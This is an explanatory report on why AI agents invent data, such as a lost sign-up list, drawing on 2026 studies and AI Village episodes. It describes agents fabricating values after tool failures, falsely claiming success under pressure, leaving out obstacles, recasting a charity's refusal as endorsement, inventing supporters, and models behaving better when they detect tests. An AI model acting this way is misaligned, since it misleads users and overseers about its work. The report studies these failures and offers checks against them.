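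Further training on new facts can make a model worse at judging whether it can answer a question. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, located the signal for this judgment about two-thirds of the way through the network, whereas earlier work had placed stored facts about a third of the way through. When they taught seven models new facts, all seven answered more questions correctly, but six became worse at predicting which questions they would get right. In the worst case, a 3-billion-parameter model gained 12 points of accuracy while its judgment fell to near chance. Training the judgment separately repaired most of the damage. These results suggest that developers who update a model's knowledge can't assume its judgment of what it knows will stay accurate.

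A model's answers show little of any uncertainty it registers internally. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in only 24.7% of their wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge is therefore a useful warning, but its absence is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, because 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong.

### A request that assumes the list exists

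The instruction "Recover last month's sign-up list" implies that there was a list last month. An agent that takes the request at face value will look for ways to produce the list and may not consider whether anyone ever made one. This happened in the Village when o3 gave an instruction to look up the contact list and Sonnet responded by creating a file.

Language models that answer an incomplete question rarely point out what is missing. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that didn't specify what they referred to, such as who won "the final" without naming the competition. Some models asked for clarification, but only 27 of the 471 attempted answers (5.7%) stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context. The rest read as if the question had been complete, and about half of all attempted answers were wrong.

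The reply options in a prompt also affect how often models abstain. Moon added one line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain". With the stated threshold at 75%, the average abstention rate rose from 20% to 91%. No change of threshold had come close to that effect, so much of a model's apparent caution or recklessness may depend on whether the prompt offers abstention as an option. But the models now abstained far too often. When forced to answer, they got between 35% and 61% of the questions right, so by declining nine in ten they withheld many correct answers.

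Giving a model the option to decline doesn't always help, as the three wrong birthdays show. All this evidence comes from short factual questions, so applying it to an agent that has spent an hour searching folders is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. The studio owner can easily avoid presupposing that a list exists by first asking whether anyone saved one.

### How a guess becomes a memory

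An invented value does the most lasting damage when an agent saves it. The software often has agents condense older material into shorter notes to free up room in the context window, a process called compaction. Suppose the studio's agent makes up twelve addresses to test a mailing form and writes "12 placeholder emails added, replace before sending". After a few rounds of compaction, the note might read "mailing list: 12 contacts", and the next session would start from that version.

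AI Village's organisers think o3 invented placeholder data and later lost track of the fact that it was fake. When they gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account, it got stuck and proposed a made-up account name and password. When they asked it to create a personal website under similar conditions, it invented a person called Alex Doe. The organisers compared the models in the project and concluded that o3 did this a lot and that none of the other agents had the habit. They published examples but no counts, so the comparison is an informed judgment by people who watched the agents for months. It also doesn't show whether o3 is more likely than other models to lose track of a given placeholder or just creates more of them.

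Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, provides stronger evidence that condensing notes removes the label. The study tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that turn conversations into stored "facts" for agents. In the test conversations, someone mentions early on that a colleague, Alice, is an administrator. Her access is later reduced, but the conversation doesn't mention the change. Both products stored a statement that Alice had been promoted to administrator, with nothing to indicate that it might be out of date. An agent deciding on her requests then wrongly granted 69% of them with one product and 75% with the other. When the conversation included the correction, both products updated the record and the agent granted none.

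Kwon also varied the wording of the note while keeping the claim false. With "Alice's clearance is admin", all five models tested wrongly granted 81% of requests. With "Alice is probably an admin", the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model. The note's stated source made little difference. Words like "probably" therefore made the agents more cautious, but compaction tends to drop them. Storing the original remark word for word would keep them. The scenarios were few and artificial, and the exact percentages partly reflect the mix of requests, but the pattern held across models from four providers.

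The problem also occurs outside constructed scenarios. In *Memory Is a Derivation*, Liu and Zhao (2026) checked whether 400 notes that memory systems had written from two collections of conversations were supported by the earlier conversation. Many notes that seemed unsupported had evidence elsewhere in the history. After this wider search, 17–21% still lacked support. Typical faults include adding a cause nobody mentioned and recording a plan as something that had happened. For example, "we should collect sign-ups" could become "sign-ups collected", and an agent that later read this note would have good reason to look for a list.

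Checking notes before saving them didn't help much. The models that Liu and Zhao used as checkers let through 59–89% of the unsupported notes. One of them, when given the wider history, accepted about 90% of the valid notes and 81% of the unsupported ones, so its approval did little to distinguish between them. The exact figures are uncertain because language models also supplied most of the labels for which notes were supported. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) also warns that when a research agent merges its notes, a tentative finding can become a firm one with no record of how it changed.

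A false note in an agent's memory can override the evidence in its current task. *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (2026) describes an agent whose memory wrongly linked the word "Tuesday" with doubling a number. On a new arithmetic problem, the agent worked out that the answer was 61, then doubled it and answered 122.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) found a more persistent form of confabulation in agents that write down lessons after each failed attempt. One agent, told to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, wrote fourteen lessons in a row about a tomato and a microwave, although the software restated the correct task before every attempt. Across the sixteen tasks where the lessons had become most repetitive, none of the 121 mentioned the right object.

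It is less clear how much harm these notes did. When the researchers wiped the memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the sixteen tasks on the first try. With its notes, it had needed seven and eight attempts for those two. It failed the other fourteen either way. The agent also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, and the newer GPT-4o-mini always named the right object. Current agents are unlikely to mistake a mug for a tomato fourteen times. But the four-day search for the contact list suggests that stronger models could also trust their notes over a correction.

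### From a rejection to an endorsement

When agents share a chat, the others can take one agent's mistake as fact. The clearest example is the email campaign for the Village's benefits tool, in which agents ended up describing two refusals from the charity Heifer International as praise.

The account first changed within a single message, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. It called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people approve of a product. That message still mentioned the refusal, so a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction. Later emails left out the refusal and claimed increasing approval. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool valuable, and in one email that a senior director had tested it. It told another charity, GiveDirectly, that Heifer had measured how fast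 the tool loaded, when o3 had done so. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool and that one or two other charities were about to join. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote that Heifer had praised its potential for addiction recovery programmes. By the end, Claude Opus 4.1 was claiming that the tool had been deployed worldwide.

An agent that joined late would have found four colleagues agreeing that Heifer approved of the tool. Their agreement was no stronger evidence than Sonnet 4.5's original message, since all four had relied on it. The agent would have had to open Heifer's replies to learn anything more.

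But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the same models soon invented supporters while promoting a puzzle game, without a misleading message from a colleague to start them off. Haiku said that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game, and Opus said that many teachers were using it as a warm-up. The falsehoods usually began only after several emails, so an agent's own earlier emails may have had the same effect as the colleagues' messages in the Heifer case, with each exaggeration becoming the starting point for the next. This is a guess, because nobody ran the same campaign with the earlier emails hidden.

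The invented email addresses are easier to explain. A charity's address is often a common word such as "info" followed by the name of its website, so a model can produce one without looking anything up. Emails to the invented addresses bounced, which exposed the error, but there was no such signal when an email misdescribed Heifer. AI Village has since told the agents not to send unsolicited emails.

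In a more recent episode, a shared interpretation turned into an invented event. In August 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 owed play money on a prediction market, and users were pressing it to repay. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a blog post by the spectator floomf2653, reconstructs what happened from the Village's recordings. After someone broke into Opus 4.6's account, another agent, GLM-5.2, described the users' messages as a coordinated pressure campaign. About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring spam to ignoring all pressure over the loan.

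The next morning Claude Opus 4.5 found messages it had sent to one of the users the day before, passing on a request that Opus 4.6 hand over its money. They didn't fit the story the agents now shared. Opus 4.5 wrote "I don't remember sending those specific messages" and concluded that someone had impersonated it. GLM-5.2 accepted this because impersonation matched the pattern it was already tracking. The recordings show Opus 4.5 sending the messages. The spectator's timestamps are approximate, and the claim that GLM-5.2's description changed the others' behaviour is an interpretation. Still, the impersonation explanation filled a gap, much as the patient Henry's adopted children did.

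### Error or deception

Many of these falsehoods were convenient for the agents, so people dispute whether to call them lies. AI Village's organisers take seriously both the possibility that they were lies and the possibility that they weren't. They point out that the Claude models exaggerated their successes when they seemingly had the information to do better, and that o3 repeatedly made up reasons why it should be in charge. In experiments elsewhere, models have stated an intention to lie and then lied, but AI Village has produced no such case.

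Opus 4.1 is the hardest case because its notes contained both the refusal and the claim of approval. The organisers call the result "doublethink". A person who had both in their notes and reported only the approval would look dishonest. A model can write the same email less deliberately, because a promotional message is more likely to include an endorsement than a rejection.

The invented addresses suggest error rather than deception, because deceiving charities about the agent's tool would require its emails to arrive. The invented testimonials did serve the agent's purpose, so they fit either explanation. The question should therefore be settled separately for each kind of falsehood.

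The model's written reasoning is the obvious place to look for intent. A line such as "Heifer refused, but I'll say they approved" would be nearly conclusive evidence of it. Sonnet 3.7's reasoning about the puzzle game's player numbers contains no such line, but this is weaker evidence that intent was absent, because a model may not write down everything that affects its output.

Researchers could learn more by rerunning the Heifer episode with the same notes but asking Opus for a list of charities that had refused, so that the true statement became the useful one. If Opus then reported the refusal correctly, the information had been available to it and the purpose of the email had determined which note it used. If it still reported an approval, it had probably just copied Sonnet 4.5's mistake. Deleting only Sonnet 4.5's note would test that second explanation.

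Even the first result wouldn't prove deception, because a model that writes text to fit the task would behave the same way. The internal measurements of Nguyen and colleagues have a similar limit. A model that answers a question despite an internal signal that it has no answer has failed to use some information, but lying also requires aiming to make someone believe something false. An agent that adapts to the chance of being caught would be better evidence of that aim. For instance, it might invent endorsements only for readers who can't contact Heifer, or remove the refusal from its notes before someone inspects them.

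## How often agents invent data, and which failures set it off

In three experiments from 2026, researchers deliberately broke agents' tools, and the agents gave invented or otherwise unsupported answers 14% to 23% of the time on average. The rate varied widely with the kind of failure, from almost zero to more than a third of cases.

Unlike the episodes from the AI Village, these experiments can measure how often agents invent data, but only for requests where something has gone wrong. Suppose the pottery studio's agent gets no usable result for 5% of its requests and invents an answer to 14% of those. It then invents an answer to 0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7% of all requests. If the owner already knows that the sign-up list is missing, the relevant figure for her is 14%, because her request is one of those that failed.

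### Failures that look like success

Sethi and colleagues asked models for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, but made every tool call return the same useless result. Their 1,024 test items cover 16 business systems. The accounts and values are all fictional, so a model couldn't know them from training. The software forced the model to call the tool once, let it call again on the next two turns, and then allowed no more calls.

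In two of the eight failure types, called signalled failures, the tool result reported an error. In the other six, the tool reported success but returned nothing usable. The main test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with a short system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's request) telling it to base its answer on the value the tool returned. The researchers set aside 336 items that asked for something the tool didn't claim to provide, because a model could truthfully refuse those. That left 688 items, 86 for each failure type.

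| What the tool returned | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Unreadable characters in place of the value | 23.3% |
| Outdated information | 18.6% |
| A result without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| No data | 8.1% |
| A result cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| A server error | 0.0% |
| A timeout | 0.0% |

Of the 688 responses, 97 (14.1%) were dishonest, meaning that the model either stated a value it didn't have (96 responses) or gave a false reason for withholding it (one response). All 97 followed an unsignalled failure, and the rate after such failures was 97 out of 516, or 18.8%.

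The 45.3% probably overstates the problem because it includes relay. A reply such as "The balance is [REDACTED]" would hardly fool anyone, but an invented balance could. The figure is therefore an upper limit on how often the model made up a value after a redaction. The "no data" row is closest to what happens when the studio's agent searches a folder and finds nothing. Its 8.1% represents only seven responses, so a few different answers would have changed it noticeably.

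Only one of the models' 5,111 responses across the study's conditions gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable. A reader therefore could not tell from a confident tone whether a value was retrieved or unsupported.

The system prompt also affected the rate. Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, the rate fell to 10.17%, but a stricter version of the instruction gave 12.06%, so firmer wording didn't consistently raise the rate. The highest rate, 24.67%, came with the prompt from CrewAI, a widely available framework for building agents. Of the framework prompts tested, CrewAI's has the firmest requirement for a final answer. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested that prompt with a simpler procedure. None of the nine frameworks examined includes instructions for handling a tool failure, although adding them largely fixes the problem.

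In three other models, the instruction to rely on the tool's value raised fabrication by 6 to 17 percentage points, and smaller models fabricated more overall. Another Gemini model graded all the responses, and one person checked a sample of 30. This is weak support for the exact percentages, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0% to 45%.

### Partial data taken as complete

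Kaynar and colleagues gave agents more freedom, letting them work with real files, databases, a local web server and a command line. Each of the 30 tasks needed two to seven tool calls and had another route to the correct answer if the first one failed. The researchers introduced nine kinds of fault and ran four models three times under each condition, for 2,100 runs with a fault. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared each final answer with the known correct one.

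The agents reached the correct answer in 45.6% of these runs. In 37.1% they failed honestly, which includes giving no result, and in 17.3% they stated something wrong or unsupported, which the study counts as fabrication. The last column below, calculated from the study's figures, shows what share of the answers the agents gave were fabricated.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of answers given |
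|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 49% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% | 23% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% | 70% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% | 20% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% | 19% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% | 28% |
| Command ended with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% | 17% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% | 16% |
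| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% | 10% |

Partial data caused the most trouble. A file with half its rows missing looks like a complete, shorter file, so the agents usually accepted it and calculated an answer from it. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion". The total of $32,000 instead of $48,750 came from such a run. Across the two faults that damage data, partial data and malformed output, the agent repeated the affected call at most once in 554 of 609 runs (91%), and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication.

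The 38.3% figure probably understates how often agents fabricate answers when they receive damaged data. Of the 324 runs assigned partial data, 17 never triggered the fault, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing because, for example, the result had only one row. Agents received damaged data in only 223 runs. If all 124 fabricated answers came from those runs, the rate was 56%.

But most of these answers are probably not confabulated data, because the agent treated part of the real data as the whole, as with the $32,000 total. The 38.3% therefore mainly measures how often agents overlook missing data rather than how often they invent records.

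The last column matters most to someone who has already received an answer. Agents that met a "permission denied" error usually admitted failure, which is the pattern the researchers emphasise, but when they did answer, the answer was fabricated about 70% of the time. Part of the reason is that the test software stopped agents from changing a file's permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B reached only 4.2%. An answer given after a "permission denied" error can therefore be sound, but only if the agent found another way to the data, which the trace would show.

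### The model or the fault

Among the four models, fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% of runs for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, with Llama-3.1-70B at 18.7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 19.0%. Models that did well at the task did not always admit when they failed. Haiku reached the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% of runs against 67.6%), but it fabricated data in about half of its failed runs, compared with a sixth of DeepSeek's.

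Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. The fault explains 6.1% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the model explains 3.8%. Such shares tend to be low for yes-or-no outcomes, but much of the variation may still come from other influences, such as the task or chance. The ranking also depends on which models the researchers tested. If all four had been as careful as DeepSeek, the choice of model would have seemed even less important.

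A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of a tool result affects what the agent does, because it changed only what the tool returned and kept the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated data in 35.2% of runs with a misleading partial result, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit statement that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to 0% with the explicit statement. Llama-3.1-8B's rate fell only from 37% to 33%, so the explicit statement helps much less if the model is weak.

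### Retries and written reasoning

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents that kept retrying a visibly failing call were less likely to fabricate data. Among runs with a lasting fault, agents that retried such a call at most once fabricated 20.7% of the time. Those that retried three or more times fabricated 7.0% of the time and failed honestly 82.2% of the time. The Village's longer search for the contact list suggests nearly the opposite pattern, in which an agent tries again and again and eventually makes something up.

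This doesn't show that retrying prevents fabrication. A partial result doesn't look like a failure, so runs with partial data usually fall into the low-retry group and raise that group's fabrication rate. For the two faults that denied access outright, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried. The number of retries is probably a sign of whether the agent noticed a problem. The agents also had at most 20 steps, so a search lasting days might end differently.

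Written reasoning had a clearer effect. The agents normally wrote out their thinking before each action. When the researchers removed this step, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and honest failures, where the agent admitted it couldn't solve the task, fell from 37.1% to 28.9%. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% to 45.5%).

Removing the written reasoning increased fabrication for every model and every type of fault. With partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. The researchers think that writing gives the agent a chance to note that a result looks incomplete before building on it. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show how the reasoning helped. Someone who turns reasoning off to make an agent faster or cheaper should expect more invented answers about missing records.

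### When the user pushes for an answer

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) looked only at how models report a failure they can see. Each model received a user's request and a record of a tool call that had already failed, and had to write the reply. The 100 tasks cover failed retrieval, missing attachments, crashed programs, denied permissions and outdated data. Six models each wrote two replies per task under an ordinary prompt asking them to be accurate and helpful, and people graded the 1,200 replies.

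Although the failure was plainly visible, 22.8% of the replies claimed without support that an action, check or task had succeeded, and 28.3% contained a fabricated detail, such as a number or quotation that could only have come from the missing material. The graders still judged 74.9% of the replies useful, so usefulness and accuracy need separate checks.

The requests came in five equally common types. One was neutral. In the others, the user called the matter urgent, suggested the answer they expected, demanded a choice between fixed answers, or asked the model to hide the failure. In the studio, an agent might fail to open the sign-up list and then face a forced choice such as "Yes or no, has everyone on the list paid?"

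Almost all the false claims of success came from those last two types. In the first three models tested, forced-choice requests produced them 85.0% of the time, while neutral, urgent and expected-answer requests produced almost none. The overall rate for these models was 28.5%. Each type makes up a fifth of the requests, so the five rates add up to 5 × 28.5 = 142.5. Subtracting 85.0 shows that the rate for requests to hide the failure was at most 57.5%, and probably close to it.

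The 22.8% therefore reflects how models respond to pressure more than how often they make things up unprompted. A forced choice leaves no room in the requested format for "I couldn't open the list", and a model asked to hide a failure is following instructions when it does so. The comparison between types is only suggestive, because each type used different tasks. Zhu and colleagues also don't report whether a second grader would have given the same labels. Still, the gap is large, and it fits Moon's finding that models abstained far more often when the prompt offered that option. The studio owner can avoid the problem by asking what the agent found instead of demanding a yes or no.

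More capable models did not do better under this pressure. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate of false success, at 34.0%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest, at 6.0%, although it was the worst of the four models in the study by Kaynar and colleagues. One possible reason is that models that follow instructions well also follow bad ones. Nobody has tested this, and GPT-5.6 Terra (25.0%) did slightly better than the much smaller Ministral 8B (29.5%), so size can't be the whole explanation.

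### Why the rates for visible failures differ

The three studies' findings seem to conflict on what agents do when they can see that a tool has failed. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the tests were set up and scored.

| | Sethi and colleagues | Kaynar and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate after a visible failure | 0.0% | 6–15%, depending on the fault | 22.8% |
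| Another route to the answer | No | Yes | No |
| Pressure in the request | None | None | In four-fifths of requests |
| What the rate counts | An unsupported value, or a false reason for withholding it | Any wrong or unsupported answer | An unsupported claim of success |
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Four, from Llama-3.1-8B to DeepSeek-V4 | Six, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 5 |

Pressure accounts for most of the gap between the first and last columns. On neutral requests, the first three models Zhu and colleagues tested had false-success rates near zero, much like Gemini's. The 0.0% figure comes from only 172 responses, so the true rate could be nearly 2%.

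The middle column is higher partly because those agents could keep working after the failure. An agent that couldn't find one file might find another, misread it, and report a wrong total. Kaynar and colleagues would count that as fabrication, but it couldn't happen with a single tool that always returned the same error. The rates also depend on the model. When the tool returned an explicit message that data was unavailable, DeepSeek never fabricated, which matches the 0.0%, but Llama-3.1-8B did so in a third of runs.

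Incomplete data is most dangerous when it still allows an answer, which explains why the studies also seem to contradict each other about it. Truncated results were the safest of the unsignalled failures for Sethi and colleagues, at 3.5%, but partial data was the most dangerous fault for Kaynar and colleagues, at 38.3%. In the first study, the result stopped before the requested value, so the model could easily detect that it had nothing to report. In the second, the agents had enough rows to calculate a total.

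For the studio, these results suggest that a capable agent will usually admit it has no list if it gets a plain error and a neutral question. It is more likely to invent one if the search appears to have succeeded, or if the owner's question doesn't allow "I don't know" as an answer.

### When the tools work

All three experiments guarantee a failure, so they don't show how often agents invent data when nothing has gone wrong. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 1,000 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of the questions, the model needed a tool. The tool returned a valid value chosen to differ from what the model might remember, such as a share price well away from the familiar one, so that answers from memory could be detected.

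No model added invented information to more than 2.42% of these answers, and the best did so in 0.13%. So models that had a usable value rarely made up another. The models were much more likely to skip the tool altogether, which they did for 12% to 29% of the questions that needed one.

The 2.42% doesn't include values made up without any tool call, because Soni labels a response by whether a tool ran. Two small models that Soni left out of the main ranking, GLM-4-9B and Mistral-7B, made no valid tool calls on these questions. In several cases they still wrote "Per" and the name of a tool, followed by a plausible value. A parsing problem may have contributed in Mistral's case. Anyone reading such an answer would think the value came from a lookup unless they checked the trace.

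A model can also run the tool and then ignore the result. Llama-3.1-8B did this for 30.4% of questions and Llama-3.1-70B for 11.2%, while the other 17 models stayed below 6%. This error was most common with finance questions, where models may have strong associations with particular companies and prices. A model has no such associations with the people who attended a pottery workshop, so the error should matter less for a sign-up list.

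### What developers report about their own models

Developers test new models for similar problems and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, gives two scores for "input hallucination". Mythos Preview scored 93.8% on missing context, as when a user refers to a file but hasn't attached it, and the best earlier model scored 80.8%. The score for abilities the model doesn't have rose from 61.8% to 84.8%.

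The summary also says that earlier models often wrote out a fake tool call and a fake result, as if they had run a command or searched a database. A fake result is especially misleading because it resembles the evidence a careful user would look for. Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool and suggested something else. Even the better score, however, means that the model failed about one test in sixteen.

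Anthropic also describes hallucination in the later Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6, yet Sonnet 5 made the most false claims of success in the study by Zhu and colleagues. Both findings can be right, because Anthropic compared the model with its predecessor, while the study compared it with other companies' models and applied some kind of pressure in most of its requests. A good score on missing files therefore doesn't guarantee an honest answer when the user demands a yes or no.

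OpenAI tests how its models report problems with their work. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test called "Broken Search Tool" among its checks for deceiving users, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's safety overview, as relayed in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported their work. They performed about as well as the older model on most alignment tests.

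An agent can also mislead the reader without inventing data, by leaving out an obstacle. If the studio's agent reports on the workshop without mentioning that the sign-up list was missing, the owner will assume the attendance figures came from the list. She might not find out otherwise until she asks to see it.

Developers' results may also be too favourable, because a model that detects a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Sonnet 5 generated remarks that it seemed to be in a test much more often than earlier Claude models did, and Mowshowitz relays a similar finding for GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic says the effects on behaviour have so far been modest, which suggests that the scores are somewhat optimistic but still informative.

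### Old models in the experiments

The four experiments tested none of the current leading models. In mid-November 2026, the top five models on the general ability index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis were Claude Fable 5.2 (65 points), GPT-6.2 Astra (62), Gemini 4 Carbon (60), Claude Opus 5.5 (59) and GPT-6.2 Sol (57), according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Of these, only Opus 5.5 appears in the experiments, and only as a grader.

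Some of the tested models are far behind the current ones. The Llama 3.1 models date from 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which produced the 14.10% figure, is from 2025. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra are more recent but also have newer successors. Today's best models probably invent data less often. The scores for missing context support this, as does Sethi and colleagues' finding that smaller models invented more.

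But the evidence is mixed. Sonnet 5 did worse under pressure than much weaker models, and GPT-6.2 became more likely to leave out obstacles. 极客公园 also reports that developers who tried GPT-6.2 complained of more hallucination, although complaints in the first hours after a release are weak evidence. The pattern across types of failure is a safer guide than any single percentage, because an unmarked gap in the data is hard for any model to detect. Even DeepSeek, the most careful of the four agents in Kaynar and colleagues' study, fabricated data in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

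### From one value to a whole list

These experiments mostly involve producing one value or a short piece of work. None tested whether an agent could rebuild a lost list, so their rates don't measure how likely a rebuilt list is to contain invented rows.

The rate at which an agent invents single values doesn't determine how often its tables contain invented data. Suppose an agent invents a missing value 8% of the time, about the rate for empty results in the study by Sethi and colleagues, and the studio's table has twelve rows. If the agent decides separately for each row, the chance of at least one invented row is 1 − 0.92¹² ≈ 63%. If it decides once for the whole table, the chance is 8%, but any invention would make all twelve rows false. The two cases call for different checks, because testing a few rows would probably expose a fully invented table but could easily miss one bad row among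 eleven good ones.

Rebuilding also takes longer than these tasks, which gives an agent more chances to save a guess in its memory notes and later treat it as a fact. It usually starts from fragments, such as a few emails or an old note, which resemble the partial data that caused the most fabrication. But in the experiments, the agents mostly had to calculate an answer from the fragment they received. An agent that has to supply the missing rows might present the fragment as the complete list or invent the rest, and the existing rates don't show which is more likely.

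## Check whether the data existed and could be rebuilt

When an agent says it has rebuilt a list, the list's owner can check whether the original ever existed and whether enough survives to rebuild it. It helps to do this before reading the rows, because seeing twelve tidy names makes it easy to forget that nobody wrote any down. Both checks use only material older than the agent's table. If either check fails, the owner can reject the agent's claim without looking up any names.

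### Signs that somebody made the data

Data that existed has usually left evidence outside the agent's own writing. The best evidence is a creation event, which is an entry in the trace, a file's history or a log showing that the data was saved at a particular time. A file with contents, a form with responses, or a person who remembers entering the data is also good evidence. At the pottery studio, the quickest check is to ask whoever ran the workshop whether they wrote the names down, and where.

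Some of these marks can mislead. Even a blank Excel workbook takes up several kilobytes, so someone has to open the file to check for records. A form may exist but have no responses. If the file's history begins after the owner asked for the list, the file can't be the original.

A save command in the trace is good evidence that data was saved only if a result confirms that the command worked. Vanlightly's *Remediation* retells a user's account of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The user asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked and moved the files one by one to a place that didn't exist, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to undo the move, it kept referring to files in the missing folder. Someone who read only the agent's commands would also have thought the folder existed, but a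 listing of the disk would have shown that it didn't.

The agent's memory notes aren't independent evidence, and neither are copies of them in other agents' notes. But if a note gives a file name or a date, the owner can use it to look for the file.

### What an empty search shows

Often the search finds nothing, and the owner, like a court, has to decide what that means. Under the rule in U.S. Courts' *Amendment to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, a witness may testify that a "diligent search" failed to find a public record, as proof that the record doesn't exist. The testimony can also be used to prove that an event never happened, but only if a public office regularly kept records of such events. The Second Circuit's *United States of America, Appellee, v. William Eugene Robinson, Appellant* (1976) applied similar reasoning to a witness's testimony about a check. If the event would ordinarily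 have left a record, the lack of one supports the inference that it didn't occur.

So an empty search is informative only if people would normally have kept the data and the search would probably have found it. Let *p* be the probability, before searching, that the list ever existed, and let *s* be the probability that the search would find the list or some sign of it if it had. After an empty search, the probability that the list existed is:

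(1 − *s*)*p* / [(1 − *s*)*p* + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose the owner starts out 50% sure that the list existed. If her search would find an existing list 90% of the time, an empty result lowers her estimate to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. If it would find one only 30% of the time, her estimate falls only to 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. Repeating the same weak search hardly helps, because if it missed the list the first time, it will probably miss it again for the same reason. She needs a search that could fail for different reasons, such as looking through sent mail after looking through folders.

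File searches can miss things without an obvious error. Google's *Method*, the reference page for Google Drive's file-listing command, explains that a search covers the user's own files unless the request names a wider collection, so it could miss a list on a colleague's drive. The command includes files in the trash by default, but an agent can exclude them, and would then miss the owner's list if it had been deleted. An older version of the documentation describes an "incompleteSearch" field, which warns that some results may be missing because the search didn't cover every document.

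Long results also arrive in pages, each with a token for requesting the next. In a single report on Google Issue Tracker, a user described getting an empty page with a token for another page. An agent that stopped at such a page would tell its user that there were no files.

Activity logs have gaps as well. According to Google's *Drive log events*, Google does not log all activity, and most events appear only for files whose owners have a supported edition of the software. Google generally keeps log data for six months, and its report on newly added files is delayed by one to three days. An empty log is therefore weak evidence that a list never existed if someone could have saved it in the past few days, more than six months ago, or on a personal account.

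The owner can test the search by asking the agent to find a file she knows is there, ideally a spreadsheet in the folder where the list should be. If the agent misses that file, its failure to find the list is very weak evidence that the list doesn't exist. The evidence is stronger if the agent finds the file, but the owner still needs some positive reason to conclude that the list never existed, such as an instructor saying that nobody wrote the names down.

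### Why processing adds no information

Suppose the studio did have a list and lost it. Whether an agent can rebuild it depends on what survives, because processing the surviving material can't increase the information it holds about the list. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, a result from information theory.

Let *X* be the true list, *E* the surviving evidence, *W* the model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), and *Y* the agent's output. If the agent makes *Y* only from *E* and *W*, then:

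*I*(*X*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *E*, *W*)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and each bit of information halves the number of equally likely possibilities.

For example, suppose the twelfth person at the workshop was equally likely to be any of eight regulars. Identifying that person takes three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. An email shows that it was one of the two regulars who live on Mill Lane, which provides two bits and leaves one missing. An agent that reads the email and answers "Dana" is guessing the last bit, so it will be wrong half the time. Its answer is also less useful than the email, because it leaves out the other candidate.

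The same limit explains why plausible rows add no information about who attended. Two studios might hold workshops for completely different people and each be left with only the note "12 sign-ups". If their agents run on the same model and receive identical inputs, each is as likely as the other to write any particular table, so a reader can't use the table to tell which workshop it describes. The names look right only because the agents have general knowledge of names and email addresses.

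General knowledge of this kind makes some guesses better than others. A common first name is more likely to be right than a rare one, and a Gmail address is more likely than one at an obscure provider. The inequality allows for this, since those patterns are part of *W*. It also allows lucky guesses, because it limits only how informative the output can be on average, so an individual row can still be correct.

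Agents can still help with recovery. Two hundred emails may contain all twelve names, scattered among unrelated messages, and an agent that collects them into a table can save the owner an afternoon of work. The table holds no more information than the emails did, but it's much easier to use.

An agent can get past the limit only by obtaining more evidence, for example by finding another mailbox or asking the instructor. *E* has then grown, and the owner should reassess it. Thinking for longer or rewriting the table doesn't change *E*. When an agent reports that it has recovered more rows, the owner can therefore ask which new source they came from.

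### A ceiling for 93 contacts

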